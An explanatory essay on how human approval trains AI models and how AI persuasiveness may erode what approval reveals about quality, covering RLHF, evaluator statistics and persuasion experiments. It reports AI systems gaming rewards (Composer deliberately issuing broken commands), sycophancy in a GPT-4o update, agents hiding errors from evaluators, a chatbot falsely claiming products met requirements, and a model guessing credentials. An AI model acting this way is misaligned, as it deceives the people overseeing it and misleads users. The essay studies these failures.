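# Rising AI persuasiveness and what human approval still reveals about quality

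## How human approval is used in training AI, and how persuasion could distort it

Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, rely on human judgment to shape what the models produce. A model first learns to predict text from a huge body of writing. People then judge samples of its output, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they liked. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An approval is any favorable verdict, such as a thumbs-up, a high score, a choice of one answer over another, or a sign-off on finished work. The person who gives it is an evaluator, or rater.

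Training on human approval assumes that people approve of good outputs more often than bad ones. AI systems skilled at changing minds put that assumption in doubt. An evaluator may approve an answer because it is good or because its wording was persuasive, and the developer's records look the same either way.

### From one verdict to a changed model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training procedure. Staff start with a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and train it further on ideal responses that people or existing models wrote. Then, in reinforcement learning, they give the model a prompt, it writes several responses, and they rate each one using a set of "reward signals". They update the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

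Some of the signals used to train AI models come from human judgments, often in the form of paired comparisons. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* explains this format for customers who want to adjust a model themselves. Each example contains a prompt, two responses and a label marking the one the evaluator preferred. The format doesn't record the evaluator's reasons or whether they checked anything before choosing.

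Reinforcement learning needs far more human judgments than people can supply, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them (Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls it a "preference model"). It gives each response a score r, and the usual method fits these scores so that the chance of an evaluator preferring response A to response B equals 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean an even chance. A one-point lead means that about 73% of evaluators would choose A, and a two-point lead about 88%. The score reflects only these predicted preferences, so if evaluators favor confident answers, confidence raises the score whether or not the answer is right.

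Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three things loosely called "feedback": what the developer wants, such as a correct program, which usually takes several experts without a time limit to establish; what individual evaluators approve in the few minutes they have; and what the reward model predicts they would approve. Developers train on the prediction because it costs less than human evaluation, but it inherits the evaluators' tendency to miss subtle errors and to approve flawed answers that are assertive, long or flattering.

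Some developers skip the reward model. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, documentation for a reinforcement learning project, describes a code-completion tool that uses the user's response as the reward. The tool records an acceptance when the user presses Tab, and a rejection when the user edits something else or ten seconds pass without a Tab press. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, also trains its completion model directly, by assigning a number to each of the model's actions and shifting the model toward actions that earn higher numbers.

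Cursor trains Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands on its own, on how users respond to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company releases a version to users, turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts the model, runs automatic tests for regressions and releases the result. Cursor infers approval from what users do as they work, without asking them to fill in rating forms. In one comparison, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often than before, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

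### Where people still judge in 2026

The largest AI laboratories still pay people to compare model responses. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists the tasks of its crowd workers as "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing." In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports no meaningful differences in the training section of the next version's card, which came two months later. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the European release of Claude Opus 5, includes preference data in its list of reinforcement learning material and says that chats may enter training when users click the thumbs or feedback buttons. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* also lists human-preference data.

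Companies also use human approval to decide which models to release. Before a launch, OpenAI has in-house experts spend time with the new model. It also runs A/B tests, in which a small group of users tries the new version and the company compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and usage with everyone else's. In April 2025 these two checks gave different results for an update to GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model, that had added users' thumbs ratings as a new reward signal. The A/B tests looked good, but some of the expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI went with the user results and launched the update, then began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them toward impulsive acts. The company concluded that the new signal had probably helped to weaken the primary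 reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Sign-off on agents' work is the newest kind of approval and will probably grow the most. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours and return to the user only occasionally, so feedback will become rarer but cover a complete outcome, which they consider a gain in quality. But a person who signs off on hours of work has seen little of it happen and may rely heavily on the agent's own summary.

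However, developers also have many substitutes for human judgment. Jackson and colleagues call simulated coding environments the primary way to train models like Composer, with live user reactions as an addition. Developers also generate training data from written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude or OpenAI's Model Spec, and use AI models as graders. Even so, in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of Claude conversations by researchers at Anthropic, ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) judge that human feedback still plays "a central role" in this stage of training. It is hard for outsiders to tell how central, because OpenAI lists its reward signals (whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them) but not their weights, and Anthropic gives no figure for its volume of preference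 data.

Automated substitutes for human approval also have faults. Anthropic reports that some computer-use environments accidentally rewarded Mythos 5.1 during training for guessing passwords and other credentials, and that the model began doing so in environments that had never rewarded it. As a grader, the same model marked transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. But persuasive wording does not affect whether code passes a unit test. Automatic checks have replaced human judgment most readily where a program can verify the answer. People are left to judge advice, explanation, argument and tone, which are also the outputs that persuasion can influence most.

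### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, prefers or does through communication, whether with good reasons or bad ones. A doctor who explains clinical trial results persuades, and so does a salesman who invents a deadline. Manipulation is a narrower term for influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning. Deception, a common method of manipulation, means causing someone to believe something false.

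Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might deceive them into thinking the land is degraded scrub when it is home to endangered species. Or the person might know the facts but, under pressure they do not notice, come to rank economic needs above a forest they care about. This is manipulation without any falsehood, because their beliefs are accurate but their judgment is no longer their own.

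For training, whether persuasion is manipulative matters less than how it affects evaluators' verdicts. A wrong answer with clear, orderly reasoning can win approval without manipulating anyone. Wen and colleagues coined the term "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended", to describe models becoming better at convincing evaluators of wrong answers as a by-product of ordinary training. Persuasion can also help, since a good answer deserves the extra approval it gets from being explained well.

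Evaluators cannot report a belief as false while they still hold it. Sharma and colleagues had an AI system classify more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated. Thumbs-up rates were above average in conversations with signs that the assistant had led the user to adopt a false belief. They were well below average when users had acted on the assistant's words in ways that did not fit their own values, because many of those users already regretted it. The data are observational, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. But the contrast is what one would expect if people mark down harms they notice and give sincere approval when they don't notice any.

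Training a model on human approval can make approval a worse guide to quality. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking its object once it becomes a target. In a simplified case, an output's approval score is the sum of its quality and its persuasiveness, which vary independently, along bell curves, across everything a model might write. Before any training, a higher score means higher quality on average. If training then pushes the model toward the highest scores, and quality and persuasiveness vary equally, half of each point gained is quality. If persuasiveness has twice the spread, only a fifth is, because the shares follow the variances, which are 1 to 4. Quality still rises in this case, but more slowly than the score. It stalls once the easy improvements run out, and it can fall if wrong answers are easier to make convincing than right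 ones.

### The argument in four premises

The case that persuasion is eroding the value of human approval rests on four claims.

1. AI systems persuade as well as skilled people do, or better.
2. They can do so on behalf of bad outputs as well as good ones.
3. This power works in rating tasks, where evaluators compare, score or sign off on outputs.
4. Training selects for it.

If all four hold, an approval is weaker evidence of quality than it used to be, and each further round of training on approvals weakens it again. How much weaker it becomes depends on how often evaluators approve good outputs and how often they approve bad ones.

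The worry about persuasion depends more on the claim about bad outputs than it seems to. If true positions are much easier to argue for than false ones, a more persuasive model makes evaluators more accurate.

The argument could also fail because rating tasks differ from persuasion experiments. Most persuasion experiments measure how far a conversation shifts someone's attitude on an issue. An evaluator may have the source text, be able to run the code, or earn a bonus for accuracy. In a paired comparison, the two responses often come from the same model, so their persuasive effects partly cancel out. Persuasion distorts the choice only when the worse response is more persuasive.

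The best supported part of the fourth claim is that training selects for whatever earns reward. Jackson and colleagues found two examples in Composer. The company had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue broken commands deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts did not count against it. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Neither behavior is persuasion, but both show how readily training finds unintended ways to raise a score. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, and Geoffrey Hinton warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that the method gives AI an incentive to get a high score and does not teach it to genuinely help people.

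It is less settled whether persuading evaluators is such an easy route. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to cheat than simulated tests, because they are trying to get something done and will complain. They also argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, increasing it must produce a better model. Whether the reward does capture what users want is the question at issue, though their argument is stronger for code, which eventually runs or fails to run.

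Wen and colleagues raise a different difficulty, which counts against their own hypothesis. During training, a model is exposed to the reward model but not to the evaluators, so a trick that exploits the reward model does harm only if it also works on the evaluators, who would otherwise reject the output. Many tricks fail this test. For example, when a model exploits a crude score by writing unreadable summaries, people reject them. In Wen and colleagues' own experiments, however, approval rose after RLHF while correctness barely changed.

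In another recent test, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out replies that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They sampled 32 responses to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had a standard reward model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, pick the best from larger and larger batches. Choosing from larger batches did not change the rate of such replies much. So although Claude's users seem to like these conversations, the reward model neither favored nor penalized the replies much. The prompts were artificial, and the test covered only the choice among finished responses. Over a full course of training, a model can drift toward kinds of answers it would never have written at the start.

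## Measuring how much an approval reveals about quality

How much an approval reveals about quality depends on the true approval rate, which is the share of good outputs that evaluators approve, and the false approval rate, which is the share of bad outputs they approve. If the two rates are equal, an approval reveals nothing about quality, whether evaluators approve a tenth of the outputs or nearly all of them.

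Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, shows how the two rates combine:

posterior odds that an approved output is good = prior odds × (true approval rate ÷ false approval rate)

Suppose half of a model's outputs are good, and evaluators approve 80% of the good outputs and 30% of the bad ones. The odds that an approved output is good are then 80 to 30, or a 73% chance. Now suppose the model learns to present its work more convincingly without improving it, and the approval rates rise to 90% and 60%. Evaluators then approve 75% of all outputs instead of 55%, but the chance that an approved output is good falls to 60%.

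The effect depends on what share of outputs are good to begin with. If 90% are good, the same change in rates lowers the chance that an approved output is good from 96% to 93%, though the share of approved outputs that are bad rises from 4% to 7%. If only 10% are good, the chance drops from 23% to 14%.

Mutual information is the average amount, in bits, by which learning the verdict, whether approval or rejection, reduces uncertainty about whether the output is good. When half the outputs are good, a verdict that is always right provides one bit and a coin flip provides zero. In that case, mutual information equals the entropy of the overall approval share minus the average entropy of the approval rates for good and bad outputs. Entropy, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p), measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability p. If reviewers approve 80% of good outputs and 30% of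 bad ones, the mutual information is 0.993 − (0.722 + 0.881)/2, or 0.19 bits. At 90% and 60%, it is 0.09 bits.

Developers can measure the two rates only on outputs whose quality they know from some other source, such as programs with hidden tests or answers that experts have checked at length. OpenAI's A/B tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o update could not measure these rates, because they compared users' ratings without independent evidence of which replies were good.

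### Discrimination and threshold

An evaluator who approves more bad outputs may have become worse at telling good from bad, or just more lenient. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, measures the two separately. Discrimination is how far apart good and bad outputs look to the evaluator. The threshold is how good an output must look for the evaluator to approve it.

The usual measure of discrimination, d′, is z(true approval rate) − z(false approval rate), where z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. For rates of 80% and 30%, the positions are 0.84 and −0.52, so d′ is 1.37. For 90% and 60%, d′ is 1.03. The threshold, c, is minus the average of the two positions, and a lower c means evaluators approve more readily. In the example, the evaluators have become less discerning, because d′ fell, and more lenient, because c fell from −0.16 to −0.77.

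The table separates these effects, again assuming that half of all outputs are good. In the row for leniency alone, d′ stays at 1.37 and only the threshold changes.

| Case | True approval rate | False approval rate | Approved outputs that are good | Rejected outputs that are bad | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before persuasion | 80% | 30% | 73% | 78% | 0.19 bits |
| Leniency alone | 90% | 47% | 66% | 84% | 0.17 bits |
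| Leniency and weaker discrimination | 90% | 60% | 60% | 80% | 0.09 bits |
| Persuasion that helps good outputs more | 95% | 35% | 73% | 93% | 0.32 bits |

Leniency alone makes each approval weaker evidence, but most of the information remains because rejections become rarer and stronger evidence. Most of the loss in the example comes from weaker discrimination between good and bad work. In the last row, persuasion adds information because explanations convince evaluators who used to reject good work they did not understand, while barely raising approval of bad work. An approval means about what it did before, and a rejection becomes strong evidence that something is wrong.

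Experiments have found shifts of each kind. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 AI models judge answers to questions about images, with and without an explanation attached. On average, a plain explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers from 58% to 70%, and of right answers from 77% to 87%. Average discrimination did not clearly change, so this was a threshold shift. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so a developer who tracked only accuracy might not notice the shift. Explanations written with 41 persuasion techniques had about the same effect as plain ones.

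Extra text can also make a judge stricter. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five AI models to check an assistant's restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements. They varied how thoroughly the assistant described its checks and whether each review was labeled with its restaurant's name. The models caught practically every error at every level of detail, since they could always see the reviews that disproved a bad recommendation. But the most susceptible model rejected 58% of the correct recommendations when it saw no account of the checks and 96% when the account was most detailed. Labeling the reviews greatly reduced these wrong rejections but did not eliminate them. The two strongest models' judgments barely changed.

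Both experiments used AI judges, whereas *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 320 people. Participants used an AI prediction to help them judge whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned above a certain income. Some also read an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Explanations did not significantly change accuracy. People followed the AI more often when its prediction came with a neutral explanation, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. This comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that explanations made people somewhat worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, as well as more willing to follow the AI. The extremely persuasive style added nothing, perhaps because people found it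 unconvincing.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, report a result like the last row of the table. Participants answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and saw answers from an AI that was right 60% of the time. When the AI also explained its answers, agreement with right answers rose from 62.5% to 89.2%, and correction of wrong answers rose from 27.5% to 47.5%. However, each group had only 20 people, and more than half of the AI's errors still went uncorrected. Explanations did not improve accuracy on visual puzzles, probably because a reader can check a verbal argument line by line, while a fluent description of a pattern in a picture gives them less to check.

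Measuring both d′ and the threshold also helps separate better judgment from greater suspicion, since people trained to be suspicious of everything will catch more bad outputs without getting better at telling good from bad. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports on a course in spotting AI-generated images. The course showed analysts 50 fake images and only 7 real ones, so it might have just taught them to call everything fake, but d′ rose by 0.36 and the threshold hardly moved.

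### Choosing between two outputs

When evaluators choose between two responses, their general leniency does not matter, because they have to pick one. The relevant measure is how often they pick the better response.

Take the simplified score used earlier to illustrate Goodhart's law, quality plus unrelated persuasiveness, and add noise such as mood or haste. If the noise is also independent and follows a bell curve, the better of two randomly chosen responses wins with probability

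1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation between score and quality. In this model r is the square root of quality's share of the total variance. If r is 0, the choice is a coin flip, and if r is 1, the better response always wins.

If quality has a variance of 1, persuasiveness 0.25 and noise 0.5, the total variance of approval is 1.75. The correlation r between approval and quality is then 0.76, and the better of two responses gets the higher score 77% of the time. Without any differences in persuasiveness it would do so 80% of the time, so modest differences do little harm. If the variance of persuasiveness rises to 2, r drops to 0.53 and the better response gets the higher score only 68% of the time. Training that pushes toward the highest scores is affected more, since quality accounts for 57% of each point gained when the variance of persuasiveness is 0.25 and 29% when it is 2.

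An equal rise in persuasiveness across all responses leaves their ranking unchanged but makes absolute approvals less informative about quality. Suppose every response becomes more persuasive by one unit, which is one standard deviation of quality. All scores rise by the same amount, so the better response still wins 77% of the time. But if the evaluator approves anything that scores above the old average, the share of responses approved rises from 50% to 78%, and the average quality of an approved response falls from 0.60 to 0.29 standard deviations above the mean.

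Paired comparisons protect training against a general increase in persuasive skill only when both responses come from equally persuasive sources. They do not help a developer who compares a new model with an old one, because only the new model's responses reflect the increase. They also do not help when some responses from the same model are more persuasive than others for reasons unrelated to quality. Polling more evaluators reduces noise but does not reduce a persuasive effect that works on all of them.

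The assumption that persuasiveness is unrelated to quality may also be wrong. If each extra unit of quality raises persuasiveness by half a unit, because sound answers are easier to argue for, the better response in the mild case wins 83% of the time. If it lowers persuasiveness by half a unit, because a wrong answer can be written to match whatever the reader hopes for, the figure is 67%. The gap between these two figures is larger than the gap between the small-variance and large-variance cases, so the relation between truth and persuasiveness may matter more than how persuasive AI systems are overall.

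### Persuading a rational judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that persuasion can remain a problem however careful evaluators are. In its example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a perfectly rational judge wants just verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to question, and the law requires him to report the full result. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why.

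Without an investigation, the judge always acquits, because innocence is more likely than guilt. An investigation that revealed the whole truth would lead her to convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions by designing an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the 70 innocent. When the judge sees an incriminating result, she correctly concludes that the chance of guilt is 50%. In the model, she convicts when the two verdicts seem equally just. She therefore convicts 60 defendants, half of them innocent, although nobody has lied to her and her reasoning is sound.

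Because the judge is rational, her beliefs must average out to the 30% she started with. They do, since she believes in guilt at 50% in 60 of 100 cases and at 0% in the other 40. Within that limit, the prosecutor can choose how her beliefs are spread across cases. He raises her belief exactly to the point of conviction for as many defendants as possible. Her belief in the guilt of the rest falls to zero, but he loses nothing because she would have acquitted them anyway. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a persuader can gain in this way whenever the other person would not take the desired action by default and would not change their decision over a small change in belief.

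An evaluator with a thumbs-up button is in a similar position. Suppose 30% of an agent's finished tasks are good, and the evaluator approves any task she thinks is at least 50% likely to be good. By choosing which tests to run and show, the agent could get 60% of its work approved without making a single false statement, and half of the approved work would be bad. If she instead approved only work she thought at least 90% likely to be good, the agent would have to supply more revealing evidence. It could then get at most a third of its work approved, and one in ten approved tasks would be bad.

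The prosecutor gains because the judge must either convict or acquit. If he were paid according to her stated probability of guilt, no investigation would raise his average pay, because her probabilities would average 30% whichever one he chose. Asking evaluators for a probability instead of a yes or no therefore removes one incentive to persuade, provided that they know how the system chooses its evidence and reason well about it.

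*Bayesian Persuasion* describes an idealized case, and real evaluators are usually in a worse position than its judge. The prosecutor commits in advance to a design that the judge knows, and the prosecutor cannot hide the outcome. An AI model makes no such commitment, and the people rating it do not know how it selects what they see. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) nevertheless interprets text from models trained on human feedback as a signal like the prosecutor's. Training selects wording that makes readers more confident that the model followed their instructions, and even a perfectly rational reader cannot recover facts that leave no trace in the text. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) proposes testing models in the prosecutor's role, using mutual information to measure how much each message reveals about the true state of affairs.

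An approval rate reveals little on its own, as a variant of the courtroom example shows. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), an inexperienced prosecutor knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants and has to infer how many are guilty. If the judge is rational and convicts whenever the probability of guilt is at least 50%, the guilty share could be as low as 20%, with each convicted defendant having a 50% chance of being guilty and everyone acquitted being innocent. It could also be almost 70%, with everyone convicted being guilty and each acquitted defendant having just under a 50% chance of being guilty. A 40% approval rate for an AI system is just as ambiguous, even if its evaluators reason without error.

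### When one source of evidence is better for every purpose

The prosecutor's investigation gives the judge 0.28 bits of information, more than the 0.19 bits from the evaluators who approve 80% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones. Yet it does not improve her decisions. Without it, she would acquit everyone and be right in 70 cases out of 100. With it, she convicts 30 guilty and 30 innocent defendants, acquits 40 innocent ones, and is again right in 70.

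Mutual information can rank any two sources of evidence, but the ranking may not match their usefulness for a particular decision. The statistician David Blackwell's stricter ordering avoids this problem. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that one source is at least as informative as another if every rational decision maker, whatever their goals, does at least as well with it. Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when someone with only the better source could reproduce the worse one by adding randomness. For example, anyone who knew the truth could imitate the prosecutor's investigation by reporting all the guilty as guilty and randomly relabeling three in seven of the innocent as guilty.

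Persuasion can garble an evaluator's verdicts in the same way. If evaluators approve 80% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones, and charming prose turns 40% of their rejections into approvals regardless of quality, their approval rates become 88% and 58%. By Blackwell's ordering, these verdicts are no better than the original ones for any purpose, and worse for many.

Evaluators who approve 90% of good outputs and 60% of bad ones are not ranked below the original evaluators, who approve 80% and 30%. Although the 90% and 60% rates are closer together, a rejection at those rates is slightly stronger evidence that an output is bad. Consider someone who expects 79% of outputs to be good and ships each one unless it is more likely bad than good. With the original evaluators, even a rejected output is more likely good than bad, so their verdicts never change the decision. With evaluators at 90% and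 60%, a rejected output is slightly more likely bad than good, so it is not shipped. Such cases are rare, and the original evaluators are better for most purposes. Still, it is safer to say what an approval will be used for before saying how much persuasion has damaged it.

### Judging work that evaluators only partly see

Persuasion through selected evidence becomes easier when evaluators see little of the work, as they do with agents that run for hours. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this case mathematically. An agent acts, and the evaluator sees only part of what happened, such as a log file. The evaluator forms a belief about the rest and prefers whichever run seems better under that belief. The developer then trains the agent as though the evaluator had seen everything. The resulting agent maximizes how good its work looks to the evaluator, which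 may differ from how good it is.

In one example, an agent has to install two programs. If the second installation fails, the log shows an error unless the agent used a command option that suppresses error messages. An evaluator who sees no mention of the second program has to guess whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error. If the evaluator thinks hiding is unlikely, a log without the error looks better than one with it, and training teaches the agent to suppress errors. If the evaluator is suspicious enough, the agent no longer has this incentive. In simulations, the agent switched its behavior at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicts.

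Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the agent looks better because it makes the evaluator overestimate its work more. They contrast it with overjustification, in which the agent sacrifices real performance to avoid being underestimated. They give the example of a PhD student who spends an entire weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor proving how much work they did, leaving no time to plan the next week. The student ends up worse off, even though the advisor is better informed. An agent that gives the user excessively detailed logs to prove it finished a task makes the same mistake.

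They prove that if training on partial observations settles on an inferior policy (a way of behaving) and would not have chosen the best one, the inferior policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The result assumes that events fully determine what the evaluator sees. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the core of the result as an inequality, in which a worse policy can look best only if evaluators overrate it, relative to the best policy, by at least as much as it is actually worse. The proof does not require the system to intend deception.

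In this model, an evaluator who knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly would be right about its average performance even without looking at anything. The agent can therefore gain from looking good only when the evaluator has wrong beliefs about it. Developers could try to work out what evaluators believe and correct for it. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated cases. Ordinary training reached the best policy in none of them, while training that took the evaluator's beliefs into account reached it in three, one of them by luck.

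Even perfect knowledge of those beliefs leaves some of the evaluator's preferences unknown. In the installation example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had switched error messages off, so the evaluator's choices reveal only the average value they place on the two outcomes. With unlimited comparisons, a developer still could not tell whether the evaluator minds the suppressed errors, and might train an agent that hides them.

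In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) develop the idea of interpreting feedback as a response to what evaluators thought had happened. Their example is an early experiment in which people watched video of a simulated robot hand and approved when it appeared to grasp a ball, though the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew what the evaluators believed could infer that they wanted the ball grasped, and reward real grasping. Lang and Forré suggest using AI models to estimate such beliefs, but this proposal remains theoretical.

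Evaluators also differ in what they think a system can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safe one. Someone who assumes a flawless driver will prefer the cliff road, and training on that preference may send an imperfect driver over the edge. In the paper's human study, a simple prompt about the agent's abilities significantly changed people's preferences. An AI system that exaggerated its competence might therefore change which of its actions people approve, even if they saw those actions clearly.

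Hiding information from an evaluator is not always harmful. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2024) defines interference as giving a person a less informative view, by Blackwell's ordering, than the assistant could have given with the same effect on everything else. The paper proves that an assistant that shares the person's goals sometimes has reason to interfere, for instance because the person makes more mistakes with complete information. As long as people know the assistant's policy, interference leaves them more uncertain but does not give them systematically false beliefs. An omission in an agent's summary is therefore hard to judge by itself, because helpful summaries leave things out too.

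Evaluators also cannot see consequences that have not happened yet. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping chatbot on end-of-conversation ratings from customers simulated by another language model. Satisfaction rose steadily during training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero, meaning that on average the customers would have been better off buying nothing. Among other things, the chatbot had learned to claim that televisions met a requirement for 8K resolution when none did. When the simulated customers gave their ratings after learning how their purchases had turned out, satisfaction and real value rose together.

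## How persuasive AI is compared with skilled people

How much persuasion can distort approval depends partly on how persuasive AI systems are. Researchers usually measure this by asking people to rate their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discuss it with a persuader, and then rate their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the average shift toward the persuader's side minus the average shift in a control group that talked about something else. If agreement rises from 40 to 52 after the persuasive conversation and from 40 to 41 in the control group, the effect is 11 percentage points (pp). This is an average shift on the scale, so it does not mean that 11 in 100 people changed sides.

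It is hard to say whether 11 points is a lot without giving human persuaders the same task, and the answer depends on which humans do it. Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues point out in *This House Debates AI* that most studies have looked at single messages, used weak human opponents, or both.

### Rough parity in the early experiments

Until spring 2025, the evidence suggested that AI and people were about equally persuasive. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled seven studies that directly compared language models with human communicators, covering 17,422 participants and 12 separate comparisons. The pooled difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favor (Hedges' g, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small.

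An older and larger meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, summarized in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, had similar results. It covered 121 experiments with 53,977 people and many kinds of AI communicators, including automated newscasters. AI and humans were equally good at changing attitudes and behavior, but humans were better at changing people's intentions.

The average in the newer analysis obscures real differences between the experiments, which account for about three quarters of the variation among its 12 results, with chance accounting for the rest. Seven of the comparisons used a single written message, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old by 2025. One study of political conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied almost half of the participants.

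Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the differences between experiments by modeling the AI system, the topic and the format together. In their model, AI did better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages, by about half a standard deviation. Later findings fit this, but the model estimates six coefficients from 12 results, and it implies that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 persuade better than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. The parity result is best read as an average over varied experiments, and it is weak evidence of how persuasive a current model can be in a long conversation.

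Few early experiments used professional persuaders. For *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) recruited eight American political consultants, who wrote 18 short messages for and against vaccine mandates, deportations and the claim that US elections are rigged. GPT-4 received the same assignment. Then 4,955 Americans each read one message on each issue. GPT-4's messages shifted opinion about 3.0 points more than the consultants' when arguing for a position and about 2.4 points more when arguing against.

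Nearly all of that lead came from right-leaning positions. GPT-4 and the consultants were about equally persuasive on left-leaning ones. All eight consultants were Democrats, and they may have been bad at arguing for things they did not believe. They had not obviously put less effort into the other side's messages, which were as long as their own side's. The safest conclusion is that GPT-4 matched professionals who were arguing for their own side. Even that comparison is limited, because consultants often work in teams over weeks and rarely write messages of this length.

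GPT-4 also did well in live debate. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) paired 900 people with either GPT-4 or another participant for a ten-minute debate on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and assigned each participant a side at random. In half of the debates, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The researchers measured how far participants moved toward the opponent's side on a five-point scale.

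When GPT-4 had the profile, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81% higher than in ordinary debates between two people. This means GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time when it and a human opponent were not equally persuasive. The 81% estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 26% to 161%. Without the profile, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who received a profile were no more persuasive than people who did not.

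Because of a calculation error, the article also reported for more than a year that GPT-4 with personal data was significantly more persuasive than GPT-4 without it. In a 2026 *Author Correction* by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, the difference is no longer statistically significant (P = 0.07). GPT-4 with personal data was still more persuasive than ordinary people, but the experiment cannot show that the data was the reason. The instructions also held GPT-4 back by limiting it to one or two sentences at each stage, while its human opponents wrote more.

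### The 2026 contest with experts

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, answered most complaints about weak opponents. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, supported the work.

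In the first three experiments, a web application randomly matched each participant with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, an AI that chatted about a neutral topic. Each persuader argued for one of ten positions on British policy. Participants rated the position on three 0–100 questions before and after a typed conversation, which typically lasted six turns and 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was human. Comparing the persuaders with the control removes any effect of talking to an AI or of answering the same questions twice.

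The AI persuaders were leading models of the time, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to persuade by supplying information. The human persuaders had several levels of skill.

| Human persuaders | Background and preparation | Number | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Online recruits, unselected | 132 | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament winners | Online recruits who came through a four-round persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 pp |
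| Elite debaters | World championship debaters who chose their issues, researched them and held about five practice conversations each | 56 | 4.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | Fundraisers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations, who saw the issues a week ahead | 19 | 5.9 pp |

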